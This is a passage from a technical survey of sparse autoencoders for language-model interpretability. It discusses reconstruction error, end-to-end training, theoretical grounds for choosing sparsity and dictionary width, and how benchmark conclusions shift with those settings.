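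The dependence on L0 suggests that some of the constant nonlinear error could also come from setting L0 too low. An SAE limited to 60 latents per token must leave something out whenever more than 60 features are active. Which features it omits depends on which are strongest on that token, and a linear map of the activation can't reproduce that comparison. This explanation would fit the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, but Engels and colleagues did not test it. They suggest that some features may be transformed nonlinearly or have a dense structure that a sparse dictionary can't represent. In 2026 Shi and colleagues still described the origin of the constant error as unresolved.

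Researchers who trace how a model performs a task often include the reconstruction error as an extra component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this by calculating the error on the original prompt and adding it, unchanged, to every later reconstruction. The model with its SAEs then gives exactly the same output as it did without them. On the prompts in that study, the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained in layer 0 and 53% in layer 22.

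Adding the error back preserves the model's behavior without explaining it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a preliminary project on Gemma 2 2B, examined how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects when a relative clause comes between them. Removing the residual stream's error terms completely destroyed performance on the task. A set of interpretable latents can therefore appear to account for a behavior that still depends on the uninterpreted error.

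### Training on the model's output

An SAE can be trained directly to preserve the model's behavior. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) replaced the squared error with the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. Each training step inserts the reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, compares the final predictions and updates only the SAE. An L1 penalty still limits the number of active latents.

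Such an SAE might produce the right output by an unusual route, for example by activating something in a later layer that the model normally uses for another purpose. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version that also keeps the later layers close to their original activations:

$$\mathcal{L}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\phi\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1+\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(k)}-\mathbf{a}^{(k)}\rVert_2^2$$

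The SAE sits at layer $l$ of $L$. The activations at layer $k$ are $\mathbf{a}^{(k)}$ without the SAE and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(k)}$ with it. The coefficient $\phi$ weights the sparsity penalty, and $\beta$ weights the terms for later layers. The loss has no term for the error at layer $l$ itself.

The researchers trained all three types of SAE on GPT-2 small with 46,080 latents and compared those that caused similar increases in loss. Each cell shows L0, with the increase in loss in brackets.

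| Layer | Trained on activations | Trained on output | Trained on output and later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.145) | 27.5 (0.144) | 36.8 (0.125) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

SAEs trained on the output needed about half as many active latents, or fewer, to reach a loss similar to that of an ordinary SAE, which is trained on activations. They also used fewer latents across the whole data set. In layer 6, the ordinary SAE had about 26,000 live latents, while the other two had 22,000 and 15,000. Giving the ordinary SAE more data or a wider dictionary did not noticeably close the gap.

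A target for loss and a target for explained variance can therefore lead to very different values of L0. A researcher who wants an increase of about 0.145 in layer 6 needs 69 active latents with one training method and 28 with the other. Neither value is an estimate of how many features are active in the model.

SAEs trained only to match the model's output learned quite different latents from different random seeds, and they reconstructed the activations in later layers much less well than ordinary SAEs did. Adding the reconstruction error in later layers to the loss largely fixed both problems. The resulting latents were at least as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs by automated scores, but end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

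Lee and Heimersheim expected the new latents to influence the model more than ordinary ones. To test this, they pushed activations along one latent's direction at a time and measured the change in the model's predictions. Latents trained on the output alone had less effect than ordinary latents at a similar L0, and those also trained on later layers had no more effect than ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the directions learned from output alone may be spread more evenly through the space, but caution that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair because end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance.

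Another approach takes less compute because it trains on the language model's output only at the end. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) uses ordinary training for 95% of 500 million tokens, then a loss combining squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million. It compares this with end-to-end training throughout, at four $k$ values from 20 to 160 on Gemma 2 2B, and concludes that a short final stage is enough. With squared error in the combined loss, the autoencoder is still trained partly to reconstruct the activations.

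*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adjusts the language model to work with the SAE instead. This can reduce the loss that the SAE adds, but the latents then describe a slightly altered model. If the adjustment changes how the model performs a task, an explanation based on the altered model may not apply to the original.

Training on the output doesn't settle the sparsity question either. When L0 is too low, squared error rewards a dictionary that mixes features, and KL divergence could create a similar incentive. Braun and colleagues' experiments can't rule this out because they used a real language model, whose features nobody knows.

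### Did anyone argue for 90% or 95%?

Researchers don't seem to have justified the reconstruction thresholds they accepted. Bricken and colleagues did most of their detailed work on a dictionary that recovered 79% of the loss, although they had one that recovered 94.5%. Bloom reported 95% to 99% as a result, not as a standard that the SAEs had to meet. Gao and colleagues included their 98.2% only "for completeness".

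A universal threshold for loss recovered would be hard to justify because the result depends on the baseline. Bloom's layer 6 SAE meets a 95% threshold with the published baseline but falls far short of it with a baseline of 4. The Qwen SAEs would meet a 99.9% threshold for explained variance while leaving a third of the content variance unexplained.

A threshold makes more sense when it comes from a particular task. Bricken and colleagues had suggested testing explanations by using them to predict the latents' activations, then running the model on the predicted values. EleutherAI tried this in *Generating text using NL to simulate activations*. Using the explanations, it correctly identified 90% of inactive latents, but the model would need about 99.9% to write coherent text.

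The size of the dictionary helps explain the 99.9% accuracy threshold. With 32,768 latents, of which 50 should be active, a 10% error rate on the inactive ones would switch on about 3,270 by mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, only about 33 would be switched on by mistake. The threshold applies to the explanations rather than the reconstruction, and it would change with the size of the dictionary, but it follows from what the researchers wanted the model to do.

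Even a very high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has captured a particular rare concept. Suppose a concept matters on one token in a million, and omitting it raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by 0.000005, and loss recovered, calculated with the baseline for Bloom's layer 0 SAE, falls by about 0.00005 percentage points, so a researcher who needs that concept has to test for it directly.

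## Theoretical grounds for choosing the settings

Researchers mostly copied their values of L0 and width, or chose them by eye. Mathematicians and statisticians had studied both choices for images and other signals long before anyone trained an SAE. Their results include limits on how many dictionary entries can be active at once and methods for comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

### When a sparse combination is unique

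Someone who interprets an SAE's active latents assumes that no other equally sparse combination would rebuild the same activation vector. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved a condition under which this is true. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*, state it in terms of $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two dictionary directions:

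$$k<\frac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right)$$

If a combination of $k$ directions rebuilds the vector exactly and $k$ is below this limit, every other exact combination uses more directions.

The proof starts with $p$ linearly dependent directions of length one, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero although the weights are not all zero. It measures this sum along the direction whose weight, $c$, is largest in absolute value. That direction contributes $c$, and each of the other $p-1$ contributes at most $\mu|c|$ in absolute value. The contributions can cancel only if $\mu(p-1)\ge1$, so a dependent set has at least $1+1/\mu$ members. If two different combinations of at most $k$ directions give the same vector, their difference is zero, so the directions in them, at most $2k$, are dependent. This requires $2k\ge1+1/\mu$, which the condition rules out.

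The overlap $\mu$ can't be arbitrarily small when there are more directions than dimensions. For $m$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the Welch bound is

$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

With the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small and 24,576 latents, $\mu$ is at least 0.0355. The limit is then 14.6, so even for the best possible dictionary of this size, the condition guarantees uniqueness only up to $k=14$. A larger dictionary doesn't change this maximum $k$, and shrinking the dictionary to 1,536 latents raises it only to 20. The condition therefore helps little in choosing a width.

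Actual dictionaries have much larger overlaps. Among 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, the most similar pair has a cosine of about 0.21, which lowers the guarantee to two active latents. Trained dictionaries can overlap even more. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Sewoong Lee and colleagues found that the largest overlap in trained SAEs often exceeds $\sqrt{20\ln m/d}$. This value is 0.51 for GPT-2 small at the same width, and an overlap that large lowers the guarantee to one active latent.

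The condition also assumes perfect reconstruction. Bruckstein and colleagues give a version that allows an error of length $\delta$. If two combinations of at most $k$ directions both come that close to the vector, the squared difference between their coefficients is at most

$$\frac{4\delta^2}{1-\mu(2k-1)}$$

Suppose the activation vector has length one, the squared error is 0.1, $k$ is 10 and $\mu$ is 0.0355. The squared difference can then be as large as 1.23, while the squared activations add up to only about 1. With an ordinary SAE's reconstruction error, two quite different sets of active latents could both satisfy the condition.

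### Why the worst case is not a target

The Donoho–Elad condition guarantees uniqueness below its limit, but uniqueness may still hold for nearly every vector above it, so the condition is not a reason to set $k$ to 14. The limit depends on $\mu$, which is determined for the whole dictionary by its most similar pair of latents, even if those two never fire on the same token.

Bruckstein and colleagues show how far algorithms can exceed the guarantee. They combined some of 200 random directions in 100 dimensions, using random weights, and tested whether two standard algorithms could identify the directions used. One algorithm adds directions one at a time, and the other minimizes the sum of the absolute weights, as an L1 penalty does. $\mu$ was 0.424, so the guarantee covered only a single active direction, but both algorithms found the right combination with up to 26 active directions. Bruckstein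 and colleagues conclude that future work should avoid $\mu$ because it reflects the worst case.

A sharper test of uniqueness uses the spark, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent. A combination is unique if it uses fewer directions than half the spark. For random directions the spark is $d+1$, so in 768 dimensions uniqueness holds up to $k=384$. But calculating the spark of a given dictionary means searching through sets of its directions, and a trained dictionary's spark can be very low. In Leask and colleagues' example of colors and shapes, a wide dictionary has one latent for each colored shape. "Blue square" plus "red circle" then equals "blue circle" plus "red square". These four directions are dependent, so even two active latents can be ambiguous.

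Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, provides average-case results. For random directions and a dictionary much wider than the space, minimizing the sum of absolute weights almost always succeeds when $k$ is somewhat below

$$\frac{d}{2\ln(m/d)}$$

and almost always fails when $k$ is somewhat above it. The table compares this threshold with the worst-case limit and with L0 values from SAEs described earlier.

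| Model and width | Smallest possible $\mu$ | Guaranteed $k$ at best | Average-case threshold | L0 of existing SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 24,576 | 0.036 | 14 | 111 | 12–71 (Bloom) |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32,768 | 0.020 | 25 | 434 | about 200 (best in tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,768 | 0.015 | 34 | 985 | 50 (He and colleagues) |

The thresholds are rough because the formula applies to very wide dictionaries. In the experiment with 200 directions, it would give 72, far more than the 26 at which both algorithms still succeeded. Even so, nearly every L0 in the table lies between the two limits, where the worst-case result doesn't guarantee uniqueness and the average-case result doesn't predict failure. Neither result therefore separates a good L0 from a bad one.

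The average-case threshold is probably too generous for SAEs. Compressed sensing algorithms search for the best combination separately for each vector, while an SAE's encoder applies one linear map and a cut-off. Shi and colleagues note that, to recover every combination, a single linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features. Sparse optimization can recover them with a number that grows only linearly, apart from a logarithmic factor.

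A simple case shows how interference between features limits the one-step encoder. Suppose that GPT-2 small had 24,576 features in random directions, each with strength 1 when active, and that the encoder fired a latent whenever the activation measured along its direction exceeded one half. Each active feature would add a small random amount to the measurement for every inactive one. About three inactive latents would fire by mistake with 14 active features, and about 600 with 50. A trained encoder can do better by adjusting its weights and thresholds, but it can't fully correct for a different set of interfering features on every token.

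A slower algorithm would come closer to the theoretical threshold, but better encoders haven't produced better latents so far. Anthropic reportedly found this with FISTA, as did Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with matching pursuit. The theorems assume the dictionary is already correct and address only whether an algorithm can find its active entries. In an SAE, however, the dictionary and encoder are learned together.

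### When data determine the dictionary

A second group of theorems deals with learning the dictionary itself. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proves that on the order of $d\log d$ samples are enough to determine it. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm, which needs more samples and works when each sample has at most on the order of $\sqrt d$ active entries. For GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, $\sqrt d$ is about 28 and $d\ln d$ is about 5,100, although the theorems leave the constants open. SAE training uses billions of samples, so it has enough data by this standard.

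Wu and Yu, in *Local Identifiability of ℓ1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (2018), asked when the correct dictionary is a local minimum of the average L1 norm. When it is, training that starts close enough to the correct dictionary will stay there. They found that this can hold with an average of up to the order of $1/\mu^2$ active entries. If $\mu$ is 0.1, that is on the order of 100, compared with the five that the Donoho–Elad condition allows.

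Neither result applies directly to SAEs, because both assume as many dictionary entries as dimensions, which means an expansion factor of one and no superposition. Both also assume that the active entries are chosen at random, so that no two tend to occur together.

*On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) gives conditions under which the dictionary with the sparsest encodings is unique and changes little when the data are noisy, even if it has more entries than the data have dimensions. Some or all of the original entries remain recoverable even if the researcher overestimates the size of the dictionary. The data don't need to contain every possible set of active entries, which matters for text because there are about $10^{155}$ ways to choose 50 active latents from 24,576.

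Like Conjecture's synthetic experiments, that result gives some support to choosing a dictionary that is too wide over one that is too narrow. But it concerns the dictionary with the sparsest encodings, which SAE training may not find.

Correlated features break the random-choice assumption of the 2012 and 2018 theorems, but the dictionary can sometimes still be identified. If each of two features sometimes occurs without the other, a dictionary that mixes them needs an extra latent on tokens where only one occurs, so the correct dictionary can still give the sparsest encodings. In the five-feature experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the SAE learned correlated features correctly when its L0 matched the true value.

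Hierarchical features are a harder case. Suppose that the feature "short", with direction $\mathbf{f}_2$, never occurs without "starts with S", with direction $\mathbf{f}_1$, and that their strengths $a$ and $b$ vary from token to token. A dictionary could replace $\mathbf{f}_2$ with $\mathbf{g}=\mathbf{f}_2-c\,\mathbf{f}_1$ for any positive $c$, because

$$a\,\mathbf{f}_1+b\,\mathbf{f}_2=(a+bc)\,\mathbf{f}_1+b\,\mathbf{g}$$

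Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly with the same number of active latents, so researchers cannot use sparsity and reconstruction to choose between them, regardless of the L0, the width or the amount of data. If the strengths of the two features always had the same ratio, the sparsest dictionary would be wrong, because it would use a single latent for both. Such hierarchies are common in language, as with "Canada" and "country", so this is a more basic problem for SAEs than the size of $\mu$.

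### Width as a budget

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats the dictionary as a budget of $N$ latents to divide among features. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and its reconstruction error with $n_i$ latents is $L_i(n_i)$. The best division minimizes

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i n_i=N$$

If every feature were a single direction, one latent would reconstruct each feature perfectly, and the right dictionary size would be the number of features. But for a feature manifold, which is a curved set of directions such as a circle, adding latents can keep reducing the error. If only one latent fires for any given point on a circle, 10 evenly spaced latents leave about 3% of the variance unexplained and 20 leave 0.8%. No finite number of latents brings the error to zero, so the dictionary is not complete at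 any size.

For circles, the error falls as $1/n_i^2$, where $n_i$ is the number of latents given to feature $i$, and the best $n_i$ is proportional to the cube root of the feature's frequency. A circle that occurs 1,000 times as often as another should get ten times as many latents. An SAE trained for low error may therefore use many latents for a common circle and none for rare concepts.

The number of latents needed to represent a circle also depends on L0. Four latents, one for each direction along two axes, can reconstruct any point on the circle exactly if two can fire at once. A researcher must therefore decide how many latents may describe one feature before choosing the dictionary size.

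The analysis assumes that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces and that absorption doesn't happen. It acknowledges that both assumptions fail in practice and makes them for convenience. The first is especially restrictive because a 768-dimensional space has room for at most 384 perpendicular planes, each of which could hold one circle. The model can help explain how error changes with width, but the researcher must supply $N$.

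### Comparing settings by Bayesian evidence

Bayesian model selection compares sparsity levels and dictionary sizes directly. For a dictionary $D$ with $m$ entries and a prior with sparsity $s$, it calculates the probability of the data $X$ averaged over all possible dictionaries:

$$p(X\mid m,s)=\int p(X\mid D,m,s)\,p(D\mid m,s)\,\mathrm{d}D$$

This quantity, called the evidence, automatically penalizes complexity. A large dictionary may fit the data well at its best setting, but it spreads its probability over many settings that fit badly. Extra entries raise the evidence only if they improve the fit enough to offset that penalty.

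In the late 2000s, Pietro Berkes, Richard Turner and Maneesh Sahani applied the method to natural images in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*. They argued that sparse-coding researchers had no principled way to choose how sparse or overcomplete a representation should be. SAE researchers later faced the same problem. After checking the method on artificial data, they found that extremely sparse distributions fitted natural images best, but the best dictionary had only modestly more entries than the data had dimensions.

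Berkes, Turner and Sahani's method is useful for SAEs because it chose sparsity and dictionary size together, and high sparsity didn't require a very large dictionary. The values don't carry over, because image pixels differ from activations, which a network has learned to pack with features. The method also used a Student-t prior, a bell-shaped curve with a sharp peak and heavy tails. Under this prior, most coefficients are close to zero but none is exactly zero, so the result doesn't correspond to a particular L0. Another prior could also favor a different dictionary size.

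The integral is also hard to calculate for a large SAE because it averages over all possible weight values and would have to be recalculated for every combination of settings.

Variational methods replace such averages with an approximation that a network can learn. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested an SAE based on this idea. The encoder produces a mean and a variance for each latent, and the model samples a value from each distribution before keeping the $k$ largest. The noise limits how much information one latent can carry. Baker and Li hoped it would make nearly identical latents harder to distinguish and favor general ones, so that researchers would no longer have to control this indirectly through dictionary width.

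On a one-layer language model, the variational SAE explained only 33% of the variance, compared with 90% for an ordinary TopK SAE. Removing the term that pulls the latents towards the prior raised this only to 35%, so the random sampling caused nearly all of the drop. The values just above and just below the TopK cut-off are so close together that a little noise changes which latents fire. When the researchers ran the same token through one trained SAE twice, the two sets of active latents overlapped little more than random sets would.

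The failure concerns noise added before a hard selection, and it doesn't count against comparing settings by their evidence. The experiment also couldn't show which settings to choose, because Baker and Li fixed $k$ at 256 and the width at 2,048 (four latents per dimension).

### The shortest description

Minimum description length is a related principle that is easier to apply. It favors the SAE that lets someone transmit the activations in the fewest bits at a given accuracy. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a friend the active latents for each token, together with a decoder that turns them back into activation vectors. An upper limit on the length of one token's message is roughly

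$$\mathrm{DL}\lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 m)$$

where $B$ is the number of bits needed for one latent's strength and $\log_2 m$ the number needed to identify it. The formula leaves out the decoder, because the sender transmits it only once.

Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small has an L0 of 65 and about 25,000 latents. With 7 bits for each strength, its description takes about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation vector at 7 bits each takes 5,376. For the other extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the bits that identify the latent by the bits for its strength. Adding them, as in the formula, gives about 2,006 bits. Bloom's SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and it is the only one of the three that loses information.

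Under the same formula, doubling the dictionary adds one bit for every active latent. For an SAE with 24,576 latents and $B=7$, doubling shortens the description if L0 falls by more than 4.4% at the same error, a requirement that is easy to meet. By Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4, 131,072 latents with $k=32$ and 16,384 latents with $k=128$ have nearly the same error, but the first takes 768 bits and the second 2,688. Description length can therefore strongly favor wide dictionaries with a low L0, the settings in which Chanin and colleagues found the most absorption.

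Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with different widths and L0 values but the same squared error of 0.015, and rounded the activations to about 5 bits. They then calculated the description length from how often each latent took each value, which is more precise than the upper limit:

$$H=-\sum_{i}\sum_{v}p_i(v)\log_2 p_i(v)$$

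Here $p_i(v)$ is the share of images on which latent $i$ has the rounded value $v$. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had latents for small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with a low L0 had latents for almost complete digits. The shortest description came from an SAE between these extremes, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

This is a success for the principle, because the calculation picked out the latents that a person would probably prefer. The researchers also noticed that the description started to get longer at about the width where dead latents became more common, though they didn't test this systematically. Conjecture had used dead latents as a sign that a dictionary was too large. But MNIST is much simpler than a language model's activations, so the test doesn't show whether the method would find the right latents in a language model.

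Minimizing description length can select the wrong dictionary when features are correlated. Suppose that two on/off features each occur on 10% of tokens. The SAE can have one latent for each, or it can add a third for the pair and use the other two only when a feature occurs alone. If the features are independent, the two-latent dictionary takes 0.938 bits per token and the three-latent one takes 0.954, so minimizing description length keeps the features separate. If their correlation is 0.5, the figures are 0.938 and 0.837, so it selects the three-latent dictionary even though the model has only two features. Minimizing L0 alone would select the extra latent in both cases, so description length is still an improvement.

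The width that minimizes description length also depends on the code. Suppose that 10% of tokens mention an animal and that half of these mention a bird. If the code treats latents independently, an "animal" latent that fires on every animal and a "bird" latent together take 0.755 bits per token. The two take 0.573 bits if the "animal" latent doesn't fire on birds, which is absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a hierarchical code that sends the "bird" latent only when "animal" is active. This takes 0.569 bits and lets the "animal" latent fire on every animal. A researcher choosing a width by description length must therefore first decide which relations between latents the code should exploit.

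The main practical objection is that the comparison requires every SAE to have nearly the same reconstruction error. Otherwise, one SAE may have a shorter description only because it leaves more out. On GPT-2 small, a 10% difference in squared error is equivalent to about 58 bits per token if the error is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. Doubling the width of Bloom's SAE adds 65 bits, so a modest mismatch in error could offset most of that increase. In the MNIST test, the errors differed by less than 1%.

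Matching errors this closely on a language model would require training several SAEs at each width to find the right L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that such a search may take a lot of compute. They suggest that future SAEs could include the description length in the training loss.

Fixing the reconstruction error first avoids one weakness of the information measure that Bricken and colleagues tried and abandoned, but the researcher still has to choose the reconstruction target. A stricter target will generally require more active latents, a wider dictionary or both. The method replaces two unknown settings, the number of active latents and the dictionary size, with this one target, and there is no agreed value for it among published SAEs.

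### Matching the length of the activation

The last approach is geometric. Top-AFA, the method from Lee and colleagues, matches the combined length of each token's active latents to that of the activation vector. Its justification is a theorem for the case in which the dictionary reconstructs the vector exactly, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$. If $\mu$ is again the largest overlap, then

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2}{1+\mu(m-1)}\le\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2\le\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2}{1-\mu(m-1)}$$

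The upper limit is meaningful only if $\mu(m-1)$ is below 1. The Welch bound implies that this product is at least 1 whenever the dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so the theorem gives no upper limit for any dictionary that an SAE would use. The product is at least 429 for 12,288 latents, the width that Lee and colleagues used for GPT-2 small.

A more careful proof can replace $m$ with the number of active latents, because inactive ones contribute nothing. The upper limit then exists for up to about 29 active latents in the best possible dictionary. The average case is again much better than the worst case. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the two squared lengths typically differ by about 5% or less, however many latents are active. But latents that fire together on real text often have related meanings and similar directions, so their overlaps may not cancel as random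 ones do.

Even an exact match wouldn't determine L0, the number of active latents. A squared length of 100 could come from four latents with activations of 5 or from 100 latents with activations of 1. The length determines L0 only if every activation has the same known size.

In the experiments, the number came out very high. Lee and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalizes a mismatch between the two lengths, and L0 depended strongly on its weight:

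| Weight of the length term | L0, layer 6 | Normalised MSE, layer 6 | L0, layer 8 | Normalised MSE, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.0002 | 2,419 | 0.0002 |
| 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.0002 | 2,104 | 0.0002 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.0291 | 1,973 | 0.0002 |
| 1/128 | 315 | 0.1321 | 1,579 | 0.0033 |

At the recommended weight of 1/32, each token uses more than 2,000 latents to describe 768 numbers. Near-perfect reconstruction is unimpressive with that many latents, because 768 independent directions can rebuild any such vector if their weights can be positive or negative. A BatchTopK SAE reached the same error in layer 6 with 1,024 latents. At an L0 of 315, Top-AFA had a much higher reconstruction error than ordinary TopK, which had a normalised MSE of 0.026 at $k=256$.

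The high L0 is less surprising because the loss doesn't penalize the number of active latents, so the encoder can reach the required length with many weak activations. Lee and colleagues present Top-AFA as a way to avoid tuning $k$, but changing the weight of the length term changed L0 more than sixfold in layer 6. They set this weight to 1/32 because that value is common for additional loss terms, and they say that why it works needs further study.

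Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's decoder-similarity measure is also geometric, but it compares SAEs trained at different L0 values instead of predicting L0 from a single vector.

### How the principles compare

None of the widely used SAE releases described earlier gives one of these principles as the reason for its settings.

| Principle | What it fixes | What it leaves free | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
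| Worst-case uniqueness | A $k$ below which the sparsest combination is certainly unique | Width, and any $k$ above the limit | Signal-processing theory |
| Average-case recovery | A rough upper limit on L0 for random directions | Width, and L0 below the limit | Compressed sensing |
| Identifiability of the dictionary | Conditions under which data determine the dictionary | L0 and width for correlated features in superposition | Theory; no SAE release |
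| Division of latents among features | The share of a given width that each feature gets | Total width and L0 | Explaining how SAE error changes with width |
| Bayesian evidence | Sparsity and width together | The prior | Image models |
| Description length | L0 and width at a given error | The error target and the code | SAEs on handwritten digits |
| Matching the activation's length | The total squared activation per token | How many latents share it, and width | Experimental SAEs on GPT-2 small |

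## How published conclusions change when the settings change

Most published findings about SAEs come from dictionaries whose L0 and width researchers copied or chose by eye. Researchers have since retested several kinds of finding with other values of L0 and width, with another random seed, or on a language model with random weights. Some conclusions held in almost every setting they tried, while others held only within the usual range of L0. Many individual latents didn't reappear in a second training run.

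### Rankings of SAE types

SAEBench covers more settings than most comparisons of SAE types. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ran from about 20 to several hundred. The best L0 depended on the measure:

| Measure | What the tester does | L0 that scored best |
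|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Puts the reconstruction into the model and measures the loss | High |
| Automated interpretability | Checks whether a description predicts when a latent fires | Often low |
| Absorption | Looks for first-letter latents that fail to fire when they should | High |
| Sparse probing | Classifies a known concept from one latent | Sometimes moderate |
| Spurious correlation removal | Deletes latents for a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | Sometimes moderate |
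| Targeted probe perturbation | Deletes latents for one class and checks that only that class's classifier gets worse | Above 400 |
| RAVEL | Swaps latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language | Above 400 |

An eighth measure tests whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge, but only one of the available question sets could be used because Gemma 2 2B did too poorly on the others.

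At the largest width on Gemma, with L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL and the two tests that delete latents. They ranked only fifth of seven types on the sparsity–reconstruction curve at an L0 below 100, so a developer who relied on that curve would have rejected them.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs over other types depends on the settings. Karvonen and colleagues note in their March 2025 update that it may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other types. On Pythia-160M, they showed no advantage in removing spurious correlations, possibly because such a small model represents professions and demographic groups less clearly.

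The limit at 200 matters because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right L0 for the same Gemma layer at 200 to 250. Stępień and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs did far better than BatchTopK on absorption in that layer at $k=160$, but worse at $k=320$. So the ranking is best supported at L0 values that may be too low for this layer.

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty scored worst on loss recovered, but at the largest width and an L0 above 200, they scored best on sparse probing with one latent. All the probing scores fell within a narrow range, so the probing result deserves less weight.

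Width had a more consistent effect. Wider dictionaries had worse absorption in every dictionary type except Matryoshka, and in most types they were also worse at removing spurious correlations. Scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved. The removal test deletes a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, so Karvonen and colleagues considered whether this alone explained the lower removal scores. The decline persisted when they varied the number deleted.

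Too little training seems an unlikely explanation, even though every SAE was trained on the same amount of text, 500 million tokens. SAEs with 16,000 latents had reached most of their final scores by 50 million tokens, and by Gao and colleagues' rule for training time, a dictionary four times as wide would need about 120 million.

One of the benchmark's conclusions reversed when the team changed its training recipe. In the first release in December 2024, SAEs with an L1 penalty had less absorption than other types. After the team replaced Anthropic's 2023 recipe with the one from April 2024, SAEs with an L1 penalty had the most. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that many latents in the earlier SAEs had been dead. Absorption increases with width, so an SAE with many dead latents can score well because its working dictionary is small.

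### Would better settings make SAE probes competitive?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on the practical task of training classifiers, called probes, to detect a concept in a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Most experiments used Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

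For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They also trained five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, directly on the activations. To imitate a practitioner, they used validation data to choose a method for each task, then compared the test results with and without SAE probes among the options.

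With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any of these conditions.

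A low L0 doesn't explain the main result, because the team used the SAEs with the highest available L0 at widths of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million. Before these experiments, they had tried all the Gemma Scope SAEs for the layer and found that a higher L0 gave better probes, while width made little difference. They chose the SAEs by looking at test scores, which they acknowledge slightly leaks test data, but if anything the leak favors SAEs.

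Newer types of SAE didn't change the results much either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents, using the best L0 for each. More recent types did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Another, more basic reason to doubt that other settings would reverse the result is that an SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so a probe trained on the vector already has access to all the information in them. Latents can help only by making the relevant directions easier to find. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage. Losing to an ordinary probe is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's latents are wrong.

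One part of the study does depend on a single setting. To test whether probes still work when the text changes, the researchers used only one SAE, with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114, because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents. Ordinary logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probes on the changed text. In one task, a latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at separating English examples, where 0.5 is chance. When the team translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase. An SAE with a higher L0 or a different width might have a latent that covers both languages, so this result is less secure than the main one.

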